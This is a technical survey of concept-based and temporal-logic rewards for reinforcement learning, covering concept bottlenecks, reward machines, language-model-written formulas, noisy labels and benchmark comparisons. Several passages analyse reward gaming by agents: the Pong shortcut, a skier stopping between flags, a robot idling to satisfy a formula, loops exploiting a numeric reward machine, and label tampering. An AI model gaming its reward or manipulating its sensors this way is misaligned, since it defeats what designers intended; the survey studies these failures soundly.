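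Das and colleagues trained the Connect 4 model on about 328,000 moves by an expert agent, each paired with its correct explanation and eight wrong ones. Almost half of the moves were neutral. The researchers then trained new agents with MuZero, an algorithm that learns a model of the game and plans with it. Agents with the retrieved rewards needed about 200,000 fewer training samples than agents with sparse rewards to win a similar share of games. The system retrieved the wrong explanation for 13.9% of moves, but the agents that used it learned about as fast as agents whose shaping rewards came from the correct concepts.

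In Lunar Lander, retrieval was almost perfect, and agents did about as well as they did with the expert reward. This is a weak test, because the concepts (position, speed, tilt, each leg's contact with the ground, fuel use, and landing) came from that reward. The experiment shows that the model can reproduce a reward function from that function's parts. It did not include an agent trained with sparse rewards, so it does not show how much the concepts helped.

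The Connect 4 result is better evidence that concepts can speed up learning, but the saving of 200,000 samples doesn't account for the resources needed for the expert agent that supplied the moves. In both games, Das and colleagues wrote exact rules to recognise each concept. Those rules could have generated the rewards directly, as they did in the Connect 4 comparison with correct concepts. The embedding model would be more useful in a domain where people can recognise a concept but can't write a rule for it. It also produces readable explanations, which Das and colleagues tested on human players in separate studies.

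### Concept bottlenecks and a hidden shortcut in Pong

State2Explanation uses concepts only for explanations and rewards, and the agent chooses its actions from the full state. With a concept bottleneck, the model instead computes the concepts first and then chooses an action from them alone.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built such agents for nine Atari games and called them SCoBots, short for successive concept bottleneck agents. A SCoBot works in three stages:

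1. It extracts the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position, size and colour.
2. It computes relations between them, such as distance and speed, with functions that a person has chosen.
3. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about these numbers, selects the action.

The tree is a copy of a small neural network trained with PPO. Delfosse and colleagues read the objects from the game's memory instead of detecting them in images for the first stage. The agents scored about as well as ordinary deep networks on most games.

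In Pong, the player has to return a ball past an opponent's paddle. The decision tree showed that the agent positioned its paddle based on the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so the vertical positions of the ball and that paddle are 99.6% correlated. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but kept it playing, the scores of SCoBots and ordinary deep agents both fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the image that affect a network's decision, had not exposed the problem because they marked the ball and both paddles as important.

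Delfosse and colleagues' main correction was to remove the opponent from the agent's list of objects, not to change the reward. The retrained agent could play whether the opponent was visible or invisible.

They also tried a concept-based reward. In general, they let an expert add

α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + αₙgₙ

to the game's own reward, where each g is a relation that the agent already computes and each α is a weight. For Pong, they rewarded the agent for keeping its paddle level with the ball. They describe this reward as inversely proportional to the distance, although the printed formula is just the distance. With the extra reward, an agent at the start of training made a winning shot about every 820 steps, compared with 2,230 for a random agent. Agents trained this way also did not rely on the opponent's position.

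The original Pong reward correctly rewarded the agent for winning points, but following the opponent earned the same reward in training as following the ball. A temporal formula about winning points would not have distinguished the two strategies either. The concept reward distinguished them by also specifying how to play, a requirement that a designer could equally have written as "always keep the paddle level with the ball".

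In Kangaroo, by contrast, the problem was the game's reward. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to the top floor to rescue her child, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving in the right direction on each floor and for moving up, with an equal penalty for each step back. With this reward, the agents completed the level, while ordinary deep agents and SCoBots without guidance did not.

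Understandable concepts can still make a bad reward, as Delfosse and colleagues found in the game Skiing. The player has to ski between pairs of flags, but the game gives the reward for this only at the end. They first added a reward based on the horizontal distances to the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there, like the corridor robot that gets more reward by keeping its coffee than by delivering it. They then added a reward for speed. The reward in the main text of their paper also uses the change in distance from one step to the next, which is zero for an agent that stands still. The final agents scored −6,530, compared with −23,004 without the extra reward, −17,098 for random play and −4,336 for a human.

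Each of these rewards relied on a designer who knew the game and could see what the agent was doing wrong. The concepts made the behaviour easier to diagnose and kept the correction short, but the designer still adjusted the reward by trial and error.

### Concepts in reward models for language models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a neural network that learns from pairs of responses which one people prefer. Its output is a single number with no explanation. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, put a concept bottleneck inside it. For a prompt x and a response y, the reward is

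r(x, y) = w₁(x)c₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀(x)c₁₀(x, y).

The ten concepts are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. One network scores the response on each concept, and another sets the weights based on the prompt x. The probability that people prefer response y to y′ is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

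Suppose that for a programming question the weight is 2 for correctness, −0.5 for verbosity and 0 for everything else. A response that scores 1 on both concepts gets a reward of 1.5, and a second response that scores 0.5 on correctness and 0 on verbosity gets 1. The model predicts that people prefer the first response with probability 0.62, and a reader can see that its higher correctness outweighed its verbosity.

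Annotators have to label the concepts as well as the preferences. For each concept label, an annotator decides which of two responses is better on that concept. Laguna and colleagues reduce the number of labels by first requesting those with the highest expected information gain. This is high when different plausible versions of the model are each confident about a label but disagree with one another. On UltraFeedback, a collection of responses by 17 language models, this strategy improved concept accuracy faster than random choice or two other strategies. Preference accuracy was about the same for all four.

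The labels came from GPT-4o rather than people, so "truthfulness" in this experiment means what GPT-4o judged to be more truthful. Laguna and colleagues did not train a language model with the resulting reward, so the reward's effect on a model's behaviour is unknown.

A language model generates its response token by token, but concepts such as coherence describe the finished text. The reward therefore scores a whole trace, like the robustness of a finished episode. It is concept-based and temporally extended, although it doesn't use temporal logic.

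### Choosing and labelling the concepts

People chose the concepts in all these systems. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) automates this choice for agents with a concept bottleneck. The method selects a fixed number of concepts from a bank of candidates, each true or false of a state. The selected concepts should distinguish states that call for different decisions.

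To measure this, they define the distance between two states as the largest difference between their Q-values for the same action. The error ε of a set of concepts is the largest distance between any two states that have the same concept values. If an agent sees only these concepts, its best policy loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy that sees the full state.

This bound can be very loose. Suppose the corridor robot sees only the concept "carrying coffee". It can still go left without coffee and right with it, so it loses no return. But when the robot has coffee, the concept is true in both cell 0 and cell 5, while moving right is worth 0.59 in cell 0 and 1 in cell 5, so the error is 0.41. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound allows a loss of 82 in a task where no return exceeds 1.

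The method, Decision-Relevant Selection, chooses concepts to minimise the total distance between the pairs of states that those concepts fail to distinguish. The concepts must also separate a minimum share of the pairs with different best actions, set at 75% in the experiments. This resembles minimising an automaton, which keeps only the distinctions between histories that affect future rewards. The method also turns Das and colleagues' second requirement into a calculation. The bank could include "Knight in A4", but the method would select it only if it helped to separate positions that need different moves.

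Raman and colleagues compared their method with random selection and two simple rules in five environments, choosing a quarter of the candidate concepts each time. When the concept values were always correct, their method came first in four environments. In CartPole, its reward was 159% higher than the best alternative's, but in Boxing it was only 5% higher. The method did poorly in Pong. They also tested it on bird photographs, for which researchers had earlier picked 112 of 312 concepts by hand. The method selected the same 112, but so did a rule that ranked concepts by how much they varied.

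The Q-values must come from an agent that has already learned the task, so the method helps to build an understandable version of an existing agent. The experiments used the selected concepts as inputs to policies, not to build rewards. The method also can't add a concept that is missing from the candidates. If every candidate in the corridor depends only on the cell number, no selection of them will show whether the robot has coffee.

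A chosen concept still needs a detector, and a detector that learns from images needs labelled examples. Earlier methods assumed a label for every state the agent visits in training, which can mean millions of labels. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) needed at most 500 labels in three simple environments and at most 5,000 in Pong and Boxing, without losing performance. It alternates between training the detector and training the policy, because a better policy reaches states the earlier one never reached. It also trains several detectors and requests labels for the states on which they disagree most. When GPT-4o supplied the labels instead of a perfect annotator, the method worked in some environments but not in others.

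### One detector, two kinds of reward

A detector for a true-or-false concept is a function cᵢ that gives 1 or 0 for each state. With several detectors, the set of concepts that are true in state s is

L(s) = {i : cᵢ(s) = 1}.

A concept detector is a labelling function, and its concepts are the atomic propositions. The same detector can therefore be used to compute a per-state bonus or to evaluate a temporal formula.

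A concept that comes in degrees, such as "close to the office", needs a threshold before it can serve as a proposition in LTLf, but STL and quantitative reward monitors can use its numerical value directly. A concept that describes an action, such as "blocks an opponent's win", needs a labelling function that reads whole steps, like the one Parac and colleagues define. A detector for "rotate wrist" could read the last few steps and report the concept when the movement is complete. Alternatively, detectors could report only wrist angles, and a formula could define the rotation.

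Suppose the corridor robot has one detector for the coffee machine and one for the office, and each run lasts nine steps. A simple concept-based reward gives 1 for each arrival at either place. A reward machine for F(coffee ∧ F office) uses the same detectors but gives 1 only for the delivery. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are:

| Run | Concept bonuses | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|
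| Coffee at step 3, office at step 9 | 1.24 | 0.43 |
| Office at step 3, coffee at step 9 | 1.24 | 0 |

A detector for "carrying coffee" could supply the missing memory instead of the reward machine, but that memory would cover only one concept. With a reward machine, a designer can write a new formula over the existing detectors whenever the task changes.

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) tests this advantage by training a labelling function on a fixed set of trajectories in which every state is labelled. The agent can then compute its own rewards for any reward machine that uses the same propositions.

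They also learn a value function for each proposition and for its negation, which estimates how close the agent is to making it true. For a combined condition, they take the minimum of these values for "and" and the maximum for "or". The estimated value of environment state s and machine state u is the largest value, over all transitions out of u, of

V(s) × (r + γv(u′)).

Here V(s) is the value of reaching the transition's condition from s, r is the transition's reward, and v(u′) is a rough value for the next machine state, computed without considering the environment. Li, Klassen and colleagues use this estimate as a potential. It changes as the agent gets closer to its next subgoal, unlike a potential computed from the machine alone.

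The estimate can still be misleading when one subgoal is far from the next. In cell 1 without coffee, the corridor robot is one step from the coffee machine, so the estimate is 1 × (0 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.9. Once it has the coffee, the estimate drops to 0.59, the value of reaching the office from cell 0. Shaping therefore adds 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.9, or about −0.37, when the robot fetches the coffee, which penalises a correct step. The best policy stays the same because the shaping is potential-based.

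In the experiments, agents still needed the shaping to learn the harder tasks. One environment had a simulated robot arm, two drawers and three boxes. In one task, the arm had to pick up all three boxes in order, although no training trajectory involved more than one box. Li, Klassen and colleagues' agent learned to do this. Agents without shaping, or with a potential that depended only on the machine's state, received no reward on any of the environment's three tasks.

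The comparison method was a neural network trained to predict each task's rewards from the same trajectories, without separate propositions. Agents that learned from its predictions earned no reward on six of the seven tasks across two environments, and had a negative return on the other. The training trajectories contained few or no successes on most of these tasks, but the detectors could learn from every labelled state, and the reward machine supplied the order of the propositions.

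## Where formulas and labels come from, and how they go wrong

A reward built from a temporal formula needs a formula that expresses what the designer wants and labels that match what happens. Either can be wrong, and even when both are right, an agent may satisfy the formula in a way nobody wanted. In the corridor example, the designer might put the steps of the errand in the wrong order, the coffee detector might fire in the wrong cell, or the robot might deliver the coffee but spill half of it.

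### Formulas and machines written by experts

Experts wrote the formulas and machines in most of the experiments described so far. To write a reward machine, a person lists the facts that matter, creates a state for each stage of the task, and decides which state comes next for every state and every possible label.

The last step is easy to get wrong because several facts can hold at once. In one task that Parac and colleagues use, the agent has to visit four places, A, B, C and D, in order. In a simple chain of states, a square containing both A and B would count only as A, and the agent would have to visit B again. Their hand-written machine therefore has extra transitions for squares with both A and B, and for squares with both C and D. It has none for squares with both B and C, so an agent that finds those two together needs another step there. Agents can learn the task with this machine,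 but an expert who wanted to treat all neighbouring pairs alike would have to notice the omission.

Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, argue that the difficulty of this manual work has confined reward machines to particular applications.

### Formulas inferred from example traces

A designer can also collect traces of good and bad behaviour and have a program find a formula that is true of the good traces and false of the bad. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) treats this as a form of specification mining, a field that began with discovering specifications of computer code. Programs often look for the smallest such formula, because a long enough formula could just list the good traces. According to *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026), the problem is NP-hard even for restricted fragments of LTL, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

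Bad examples can be hard to get, since recording one could mean letting a self-driving car hit a pedestrian. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) therefore use only good examples in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*. The formula "true" fits any set of good examples, while an automaton that accepts only those examples has not generalised. They avoid both extremes by limiting the automaton to n states and then making the set of traces it accepts as small as possible.

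The algorithm starts with the one-state automaton that accepts every trace. A SAT solver, a program that checks whether a logical formula can be made true, then looks for an automaton with at most n states that accepts all the examples but only some of the other traces the current automaton accepts. Each automaton it finds replaces the current one, and the search stops when it can't find another. The algorithm took about a tenth as many rounds as an earlier method that generated artificial bad examples, but the running times were similar.

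The learned automaton can fit the examples without capturing the intended task. Suppose the best coffee run in the corridor is the only example and n is 2. One correct answer is an automaton that accepts every trace ending in an odd number of consecutive office labels. No two-state automaton accepts a smaller subset of these traces that still includes the example. But this automaton also accepts the trace of a robot that goes straight to the office without coffee. The designer would have to think of providing such a trace as a bad example to rule the automaton out.

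The example traces may contain errors. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) groups each observed trace with every trace that differs from it in at most a set number of places, and uses these groups to search for a small formula. Its formulas were closer to the true ones than those from existing methods.

### Machines learned during training

Prob-IRM, the method of Parac and colleagues, learns the reward machine while the agent is learning the task:

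1. The agent starts with a machine that never leaves its first state. It collects episodes, and the environment reports whether each one ended in success, ended in failure or was unfinished.
2. The sensors give a probability for each fact at each step. The software draws ten definite traces at random from these probabilities, so a fact with probability 0.65 appears in about 65% of the draws.
3. It deletes empty labels and consecutive repeats.
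4. A logic-programming system called ILASP searches for a machine with at most ten states that accepts the successes, rejects the failures and does neither for unfinished runs. It minimises the size of the machine plus a penalty for every example the machine gets wrong. Rare traces carry small penalties, so ILASP can ignore them as noise.
5. The agent trains with the new machine. If the machine's verdicts disagree too much with the actual outcomes, the software learns another machine and the agent starts its policy afresh.

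In the office gridworld, agents with Prob-IRM learned the coffee task and the coffee-and-mail task about as well as agents with hand-written machines, even when one in five readings from the noisy sensors was wrong. The Prob-IRM agents took longer because they had to learn the machine first. On the task with four places, they succeeded consistently with up to one wrong reading in ten, but less reliably with one in five. A method that treated every label as correct did well without noise but much worse with it.

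Step 3 limits what the method can learn. It reduces both a one-step stay and a three-step stay at the charger to a single {charger}, so the machine can't learn from the examples to require three steps. The method also assumes that the report of success or failure is always right, so someone must already have a reliable way to recognise the completed task. The learned machine adds the memory that the agent needs to complete it.

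### Machines and formulas written by language models

*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) generates reward machines from task descriptions in plain English. A language model reads all the descriptions for an environment and writes one shared list of propositions. It then divides each task into subtasks, writes a small reward machine for each subtask and combines these machines. A vision-language model labels recorded episodes by marking the steps at which each proposition holds.

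Parac and Ardon tested the writing stage on 12 tasks, with ten attempts at each. In 114 of the 120 attempts, the generated machine treated every trace the same way as an expert's machine, and the other six machines were malformed. When the model received the expert's propositions, all 120 were correct. The tasks were short, such as collecting three objects in order while avoiding a fourth kind. Parac and Ardon trained agents with the experts' machines, so the agents' success rates don't include errors from the writing stage.

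Dividing a task also made it easier for the vision-language model to judge. When the model estimated progress on "reach a triangle, then a circle" from shuffled images, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the true order of the steps. The correlation rose to 0.99 when the software first located the moment the agent reached the triangle and the model then judged each half separately.

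In Creus Castanver and colleagues' system, GPT-4o writes both the machine and the code that computes its labels. A second model criticises the result over several rounds, and a person can approve or correct it. In a separate test on 1,000 tasks, larger open models wrote correct machines and code more often than smaller ones. Another language model judged correctness, so these scores are weaker evidence than a comparison with reference machines would be.

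Other researchers have language models write formulas. Well-formed formulas are much easier to produce than correct ones. In *LTLGuard* (2026), the small model Mistral-7B wrote a well-formed formula in 10.0% of cases on its own and in 92.8% with grammar rules and retrieved examples. Only 38.5% of the assisted formulas had the intended meaning. A larger 12-billion-parameter model reached 67.1% in its best configuration.

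A translator can also get the temporal structure right but link the formula's symbols to the wrong propositions. *GinSign* (2025) reports that one system, NL2TL, chose the correct operators in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the domain, but got both the operators and the propositions right in only 46% to 60%. In the corridor, the equivalent mistake would be writing F(a ∧ F b) correctly but linking a to the charger instead of the coffee machine.

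*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that success fell as formulas became larger, had more nested temporal operators or needed larger automata. The length of the English text had a less consistent effect.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that current models translated most requirements correctly within a few attempts, but several of them often reversed the implication in one requirement. Suppose the designer wants every visit to the coffee machine to be followed by a visit to the office, which is G(coffee → F office). The best coffee run violates the reversed formula, G(office → F coffee), because the run ends in the office. A robot that visits the office first and stops at the coffee machine satisfies it. An agent trained on the reversed formula would learn to do the errand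 backwards or, because avoiding the office also satisfies the formula, would not learn it at all.

Reinforcement learning can also train the translator. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) trains a language model to turn instructions for drones into STL. The model writes its reasoning and then a formula, and its reward is the sum of four terms, including one for valid syntax and one for reasoning of a suitable length. All four terms depend on the text the model writes, not on how a drone behaves when it follows the formula.

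### One wrong label in the corridor

Now suppose the formula for the errand is correct, but the coffee detector fires by mistake when the robot enters cell 2. The machine moves to Coffee, and the robot, following the best policy for that state, turns round:

| Step | Cell | Recorded label | Recorded state | Correct state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | {charger} | No coffee | No coffee | – |
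| 1 | 2 | {coffee} | Coffee | No coffee | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | {charger} | Coffee | No coffee | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | {} | Coffee | No coffee | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | {} | Coffee | No coffee | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | {office} | Delivered | No coffee | 1 |

Only one label is wrong, but the machine's state is wrong from then on, because there is no transition from Coffee back to No coffee. The robot receives the full reward for a visit without coffee. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return is 0.66, compared with 0.43 for a real delivery. If the detector always fires in cell 2 and training uses its labels, the robot will learn to prefer this route.

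With a hand-made bonus of 0.1 for each arrival at the coffee machine, the same mistake would add 0.1 at step 1 and leave every later reward correct. The difference comes from remembering the detection, not from using a logical formula. A hand-made coffee bit that switches on when the detector fires would also stay wrong, but one that the robot updates from its gripper at every step would be correct again at step 2.

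A missed label does less lasting damage. If the detector fails when the robot reaches cell 0, the machine stays in the No coffee state, but the robot can step away and return to trigger the detector, so the delivery takes 11 steps instead of nine.

The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of steps. If the detector has an independent 1% chance of firing wrongly at each step, the direct run has about a 3% chance of a false "coffee" before the robot reaches the machine, while a robot that wanders for 100 steps without coffee has a 63% chance.

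### Tracking a belief over machine states

Instead of trusting each label, the software can assign a probability to every machine state. In an example from Parac and colleagues, a coffee sensor detects the machine 99% of the time when it is there and stays silent 99% of the time when it isn't. Coffee machines occupy 2 of the 108 squares. When the sensor fires, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is right:

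(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

Most squares have no coffee machine, so about a third of alarms are false. The agent's estimated probability that it has coffee now rises from near zero to 0.65, and its policy receives this number as an input.

The next step is to combine readings over time. If b is the current belief in Coffee and q is the probability that the robot has just reached a coffee machine, a simple update replaces b with b + (1 − b)q. This treats the errors at different steps as independent, which they often aren't.

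*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mining robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot can't tell gold from pyrite, and it believes that a certain cell contains gold with probability 0.3. After it digs there once, its belief that it has gold is 0.3. A simple update that treats each dig as independent raises this to 0.51 after two digs and 0.97 after ten. But the cell either contains gold or doesn't, so digging there again provides no new evidence and the belief should stay at 0.3.

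In their experiments, agents with this update did dig in the same cell again and again. In a kitchen-cleaning task, they often waited in the entrance hall while their belief that the kitchen was clean kept rising. Agents that instead trusted each label outright often reversed through a red light in a driving task, because their camera faced forwards and they couldn't see the light while reversing.

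All these agents received the true rewards during training, so the fault lay in their memory of the task. If the reward had also been based on the belief, as it is in Prob-IRM, digging ten times at the same cell would have made the trip to the depot worth more than digging there once, and the agent would have had an incentive to manipulate its own sensor readings.

In the mining task, Li, Chen and colleagues solved the problem by updating the belief only the first time the robot digs in a cell. In the other three test environments, they used a neural network that estimates the machine's state from the whole history, so it can learn that repeated readings are related. Agents using these methods performed about as well as agents with perfect labels. However, the network must be trained on examples that include the correct machine state, and each new task needs a new network.

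Parac and Ardon keep the step-by-step update but add knowledge about which events are possible. For example, if a drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, a false "drawer open" label can't complete the task while the drawer is still locked. In a simulated robot task of opening a drawer and a window, agents succeeded in 98% of runs with this method, 59% when they treated each label as correct, and 49% with the step-by-step update alone. On a task that ended with closing and locking both, the method succeeded in only 53% of runs, compared with 97% with perfect labels, because the vision-language model often failed to recognise a closed drawer or window. The method also needs estimates of how often each label is wrong, which require some correctly labelled runs.

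The three methods performed about the same when the labels were reliable. In a grid where the experimenters flipped 2% of the labels, agents that trusted each label succeeded in 55% of runs on one task and 70% on another. Agents using the new method succeeded in 79% and 85%.

The structure of a reward machine also affects how errors build up. Parac and colleagues' hand-written machine for the coffee task accepts immediately if coffee and office appear in the same label. With several noisy sensors, each step slightly raises the belief that this has happened, which can end an episode too early. A machine learned by Prob-IRM accumulated this belief more slowly and performed better.

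Some errors may be deliberate. Nodari (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, found that tampering with the labels can mislead agents that rely on reward machines.

### Satisfying the formula without doing the job

If a robot never delivers coffee, it vacuously satisfies the rule that it must return to the charger within five steps of every delivery. If its wheels sometimes slip, each delivery risks breaking the rule, so a reward for following the rule throughout the episode discourages deliveries.

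Suppose each move fails with probability 0.1, leaving the robot where it is. To get back in time, the robot needs three successful moves in five attempts, which happens with probability 0.991. The probability that it is never late in ten deliveries is 0.92. Staying at the charger always satisfies the rule, so any policy that attempts a delivery gets less reward on average. Even if the errand is added as a second requirement, the best policy is to make no deliveries after the first.

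The formula for the errand itself has the opposite weakness, because it specifies only two places and their order. Suppose the robot can also move two cells in one step, but spills the coffee if it does so with a full cup. It can then reach the coffee machine in two steps and the office in three more, spilling the coffee on the way, for a return of 0.66. Carrying the coffee carefully takes eight steps in total and gives a return of 0.48. Both runs satisfy the formula, but discounting gives the run with the spill a higher return.

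If a "spill" label exists, the designer can add G ¬spill, which makes the careful run the best. Each further side effect, such as blocking the corridor for people, needs its own label and condition. A hand-made reward for the two places would also fail to penalise such side effects.

Reward machines can also contain loopholes of the kind found in hand-made rewards. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Numeric Reward Machines*, study a machine that gives a small reward r whenever the agent gets closer to a target and a larger reward R when it arrives. If there are two suitable targets in opposite corners, every move brings the agent closer to one of them, so it can keep collecting r without reaching either. The paper shows that the shortest route is the best policy only if r is less than R(1 − γ).

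In the corridor, this would happen if cell 6 had a second coffee machine. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit for r is 0.1. If r is 0.2, a robot that walks straight from the charger to either machine earns 1.19, but one that steps back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever earns 2.

### Do formal specifications prevent reward gaming?

Creus Castanver and colleagues contrast hand-made dense rewards, whose loopholes agents can exploit, with reward machines, which they call "more structured and verifiable". One could go further and claim that formal specifications prevent reward gaming altogether. The argument would be that a formula has an exact meaning and the translation by Brafman and colleagues gives every run exactly the reward that the formula assigns to it, so an agent can earn the reward only by satisfying the formula.

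This closes some loopholes, such as shuttling between cells 0 and 1 to collect coffee bonuses. But the robot that never leaves its charger and the robot that spills the coffee both satisfy their formulas exactly, so a correct translation rewards them. The robot with the false coffee label satisfies the formula according to the recorded labels. The translation also doesn't help when the designer chooses the reward amounts directly, as in Levina and colleagues' machine or the cart-pole machine of Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, where some agents settled for the smaller reward on the left.

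The stronger claim is therefore false, but the weaker one about verification has some support. Before training, a program can combine the rule about returning to the charger with a model of the corridor and search for a run that satisfies the rule without visiting the coffee machine. It would find the idle robot immediately, which is useful because people often fail to spot a wrong formula by reading it. Levina and colleagues found the safe range for r by algebra, and Creus Castanver and colleagues suggest that formal verification could one day correct generated machines automatically. However, someone still has to think of searching for idle runs, and a search over the labels can't detect spilled coffee unless a label records it.

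## Learning performance compared

A correct formula and reliable labels do not guarantee a reward that an agent can learn from. Several experiments have trained agents on the same task with hand-made rewards, rewards from formulas, or both. Their results conflict, partly because their setups favoured different rewards.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison needs a measure of success that is independent of the rewards, such as the number of coffee deliveries. Returns can't be compared across rewards because each reward has its own scale. The same direct coffee run earns 0.43 from the reward machine and 1.24 from the simple concept bonuses. Scoring every agent with one of the rewards favours the agents that trained on it. For example, if the score in the corridor is how close the robot is to the office at the end, a robot that trained to approach the office gets the top score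 without bringing any coffee.

Researchers also have to put equal effort into tuning for each reward they compare. Hand-made rewards have weights, formulas often have weights and scales, and learning algorithms have their own settings. If researchers try fifty settings for one reward and only one for another, the first may do better only because of the extra tuning.

The rewards being compared should all use the same information. A hand-made reward that reads the robot's exact position from the simulator has an advantage over a formula whose labels come from a camera.

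Finally, every agent should have the same memory. If only one agent can see whether the robot has coffee, its success may come from that information rather than its reward. Bahrpeyma makes a related distinction between a reward machine, which represents the structure of a reward, and shaping, which is one of at least three ways an agent can use the machine's state. Toro Icarte and colleagues equalized memory by giving their baseline the machine's state. Most other comparisons don't equalize it, or use tasks that hardly need it.

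### Truncated LTL: an early success

Li and colleagues made one of the first comparisons, using the robustness of a truncated LTL formula as the reward. In their first task, a simulated arm with three joints had to reach a goal and avoid two obstacles. In the second, it had to visit three goals in a fixed order without revisiting any, and avoid three obstacles.

Each task also had a sparse and a dense hand-made reward. In the second task, the sparse reward was 5 for visiting the goals in the right order, −5 for the wrong order and −2 for touching an obstacle. Both hand-made rewards for this task used an extra record of which goals the arm had visited. The policies did not need this record to follow a sequence, because they could choose a different action at each time step.

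On the first task, the dense reward did about as well as the formula-based reward. On the second, the formula-based reward did considerably better, and the sparse reward produced no useful policy. Each result came from four random seeds. Li and colleagues gave the hand-made dense rewards an advantage by searching systematically for their best weights, but scoring all the agents by robustness favoured the formula-based reward.

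The dense reward for the second task also had a flaw. Leaving out the obstacles, it was

−c₁ × (distance to the next goal) + c₂ × (sum of the distances to the other two goals).

Suppose the goals are 2 units apart and both weights, c₁ and c₂, are 1. At a distance of 0.2 from the first goal, the arm earns about −0.2 + 2 + 2 = 3.8 per step. Once it touches that goal, the second goal becomes the target and the reward falls to about −2 + 0.2 + 2 = 0.2. It returns to 3.8 only when the arm is beside the second goal. The reward as printed has no bonus for finishing, so the arm earns more by waiting next to the first goal than by completing the sequence. The drop occurs for any positive c₁ and c₂. The comparison may therefore show only that the formula beats a badly designed hand-made reward.

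Li and colleagues then trained a real Baxter robot to put bread in a toaster, using 80 rounds of ten attempts. The policy trained with the formula-based reward succeeded in all ten test trials, while the policy trained with the hand-made reward never learned when to open the gripper. The hand-made reward summed three terms: being near the slot, being far from the toaster and having the gripper in the correct position. Because the slot is in the toaster, the two distance terms reward moving the arm in nearly opposite directions, so the result depends heavily on the weights. Li and colleagues tuned the weights by hand because an exhaustive search on a physical robot was infeasible.

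### Truncated LTL against expert rewards

Truncated LTL did much worse in a later comparison. *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) proposed a reward called HPRS and tested it against truncated LTL, the environments' own expert-written rewards and other methods. The journal version, *HPRS*, covers eight simulated tasks.

In HPRS, the designer lists safety requirements, one target and some comfort requirements. For a car, these might be never hitting a wall, completing a lap and steering smoothly. Safety requirements score 0 or 1, and the others score between 0 and 1 according to how nearly the current state meets them. With one requirement of each kind, the potential is

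Ψ = safety + safety × target + safety × target × comfort.

A safe car halfway round the track with a comfort score of 0.8 has a potential of 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. If it hits a wall, the potential drops to 0. The agent earns 1 for each step at the target, plus the change in potential at every step.

One of the other methods was a weighted sum, which scored each requirement separately and added the scores with equal weights. For each task and reward, the researchers trained ten agents and tested each in 50 episodes. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached the target without breaking a safety requirement:

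| Task | Expert reward | Truncated LTL | Weighted sum | HPRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with an obstacle | 78 | 0 | 90 | 87 |
| Lunar lander with an obstacle | 72 | 0 | 91 | 91 |
| Two-legged walker | 99 | 45 | 40 | 96 |
| Two-legged walker, rough ground | 29 | 0 | 3 | 85 |
| Driving a lap | 74 | 32 | 69 | 73 |
| Following another car | 97 | 12 | 73 | 99 |
| Four-legged robot | 96 | 0 | 73 | 90 |
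| Humanoid robot | 99 | 0 | 0 | 74 |

Truncated LTL did worse than the expert reward on every task. HPRS did better than the expert reward on four tasks and worse on four, most clearly with the humanoid. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's reward, which scores slices of the trace, succeeded only on the lunar lander task, in 49% of episodes.

*HPRS* attributes the failure of truncated LTL partly to the minimum in its scores, which lets one requirement mask the others. This can make an agent reckless or timid. Suppose a lander far from its pad scores −2 for the target, and a collision scores −1. The minimum is −2 with or without the collision, so the agent has no reason to avoid it. If instead the lander can hover near the pad for a score of −0.5, but its early attempts to land all end in collisions and score −1, it learns to hover. In the lunar lander task, agents trained with truncated LTL met the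 safety requirements in 92% of episodes and never reached the target.

The learning algorithms may also explain why the two studies disagree. Li and colleagues' main algorithm compares whole runs, so a score at the end of each run suits it. The algorithms in *HPRS*, SAC and PPO, learn from individual steps and must estimate which steps affected the final score. The tasks in *HPRS* also had up to seven requirements, and experts had written the competing rewards. No experiment has separated these possible causes.

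The comparison in *HPRS* was biased in both directions. The researchers tuned SAC's settings using the expert rewards, which favoured those rewards. But they measured success using the same list of requirements as HPRS, and the experts had not written their rewards for that list. When the measure also included comfort, HPRS beat the expert reward on seven of the eight tasks.

The weighted sum was sensitive to its weights. Weighting target half as much as safety, and comfort half as much as target, cut the four-legged robot's success rate from 73% to 7% but raised the success rate in the car-following task from 73% to 81%.

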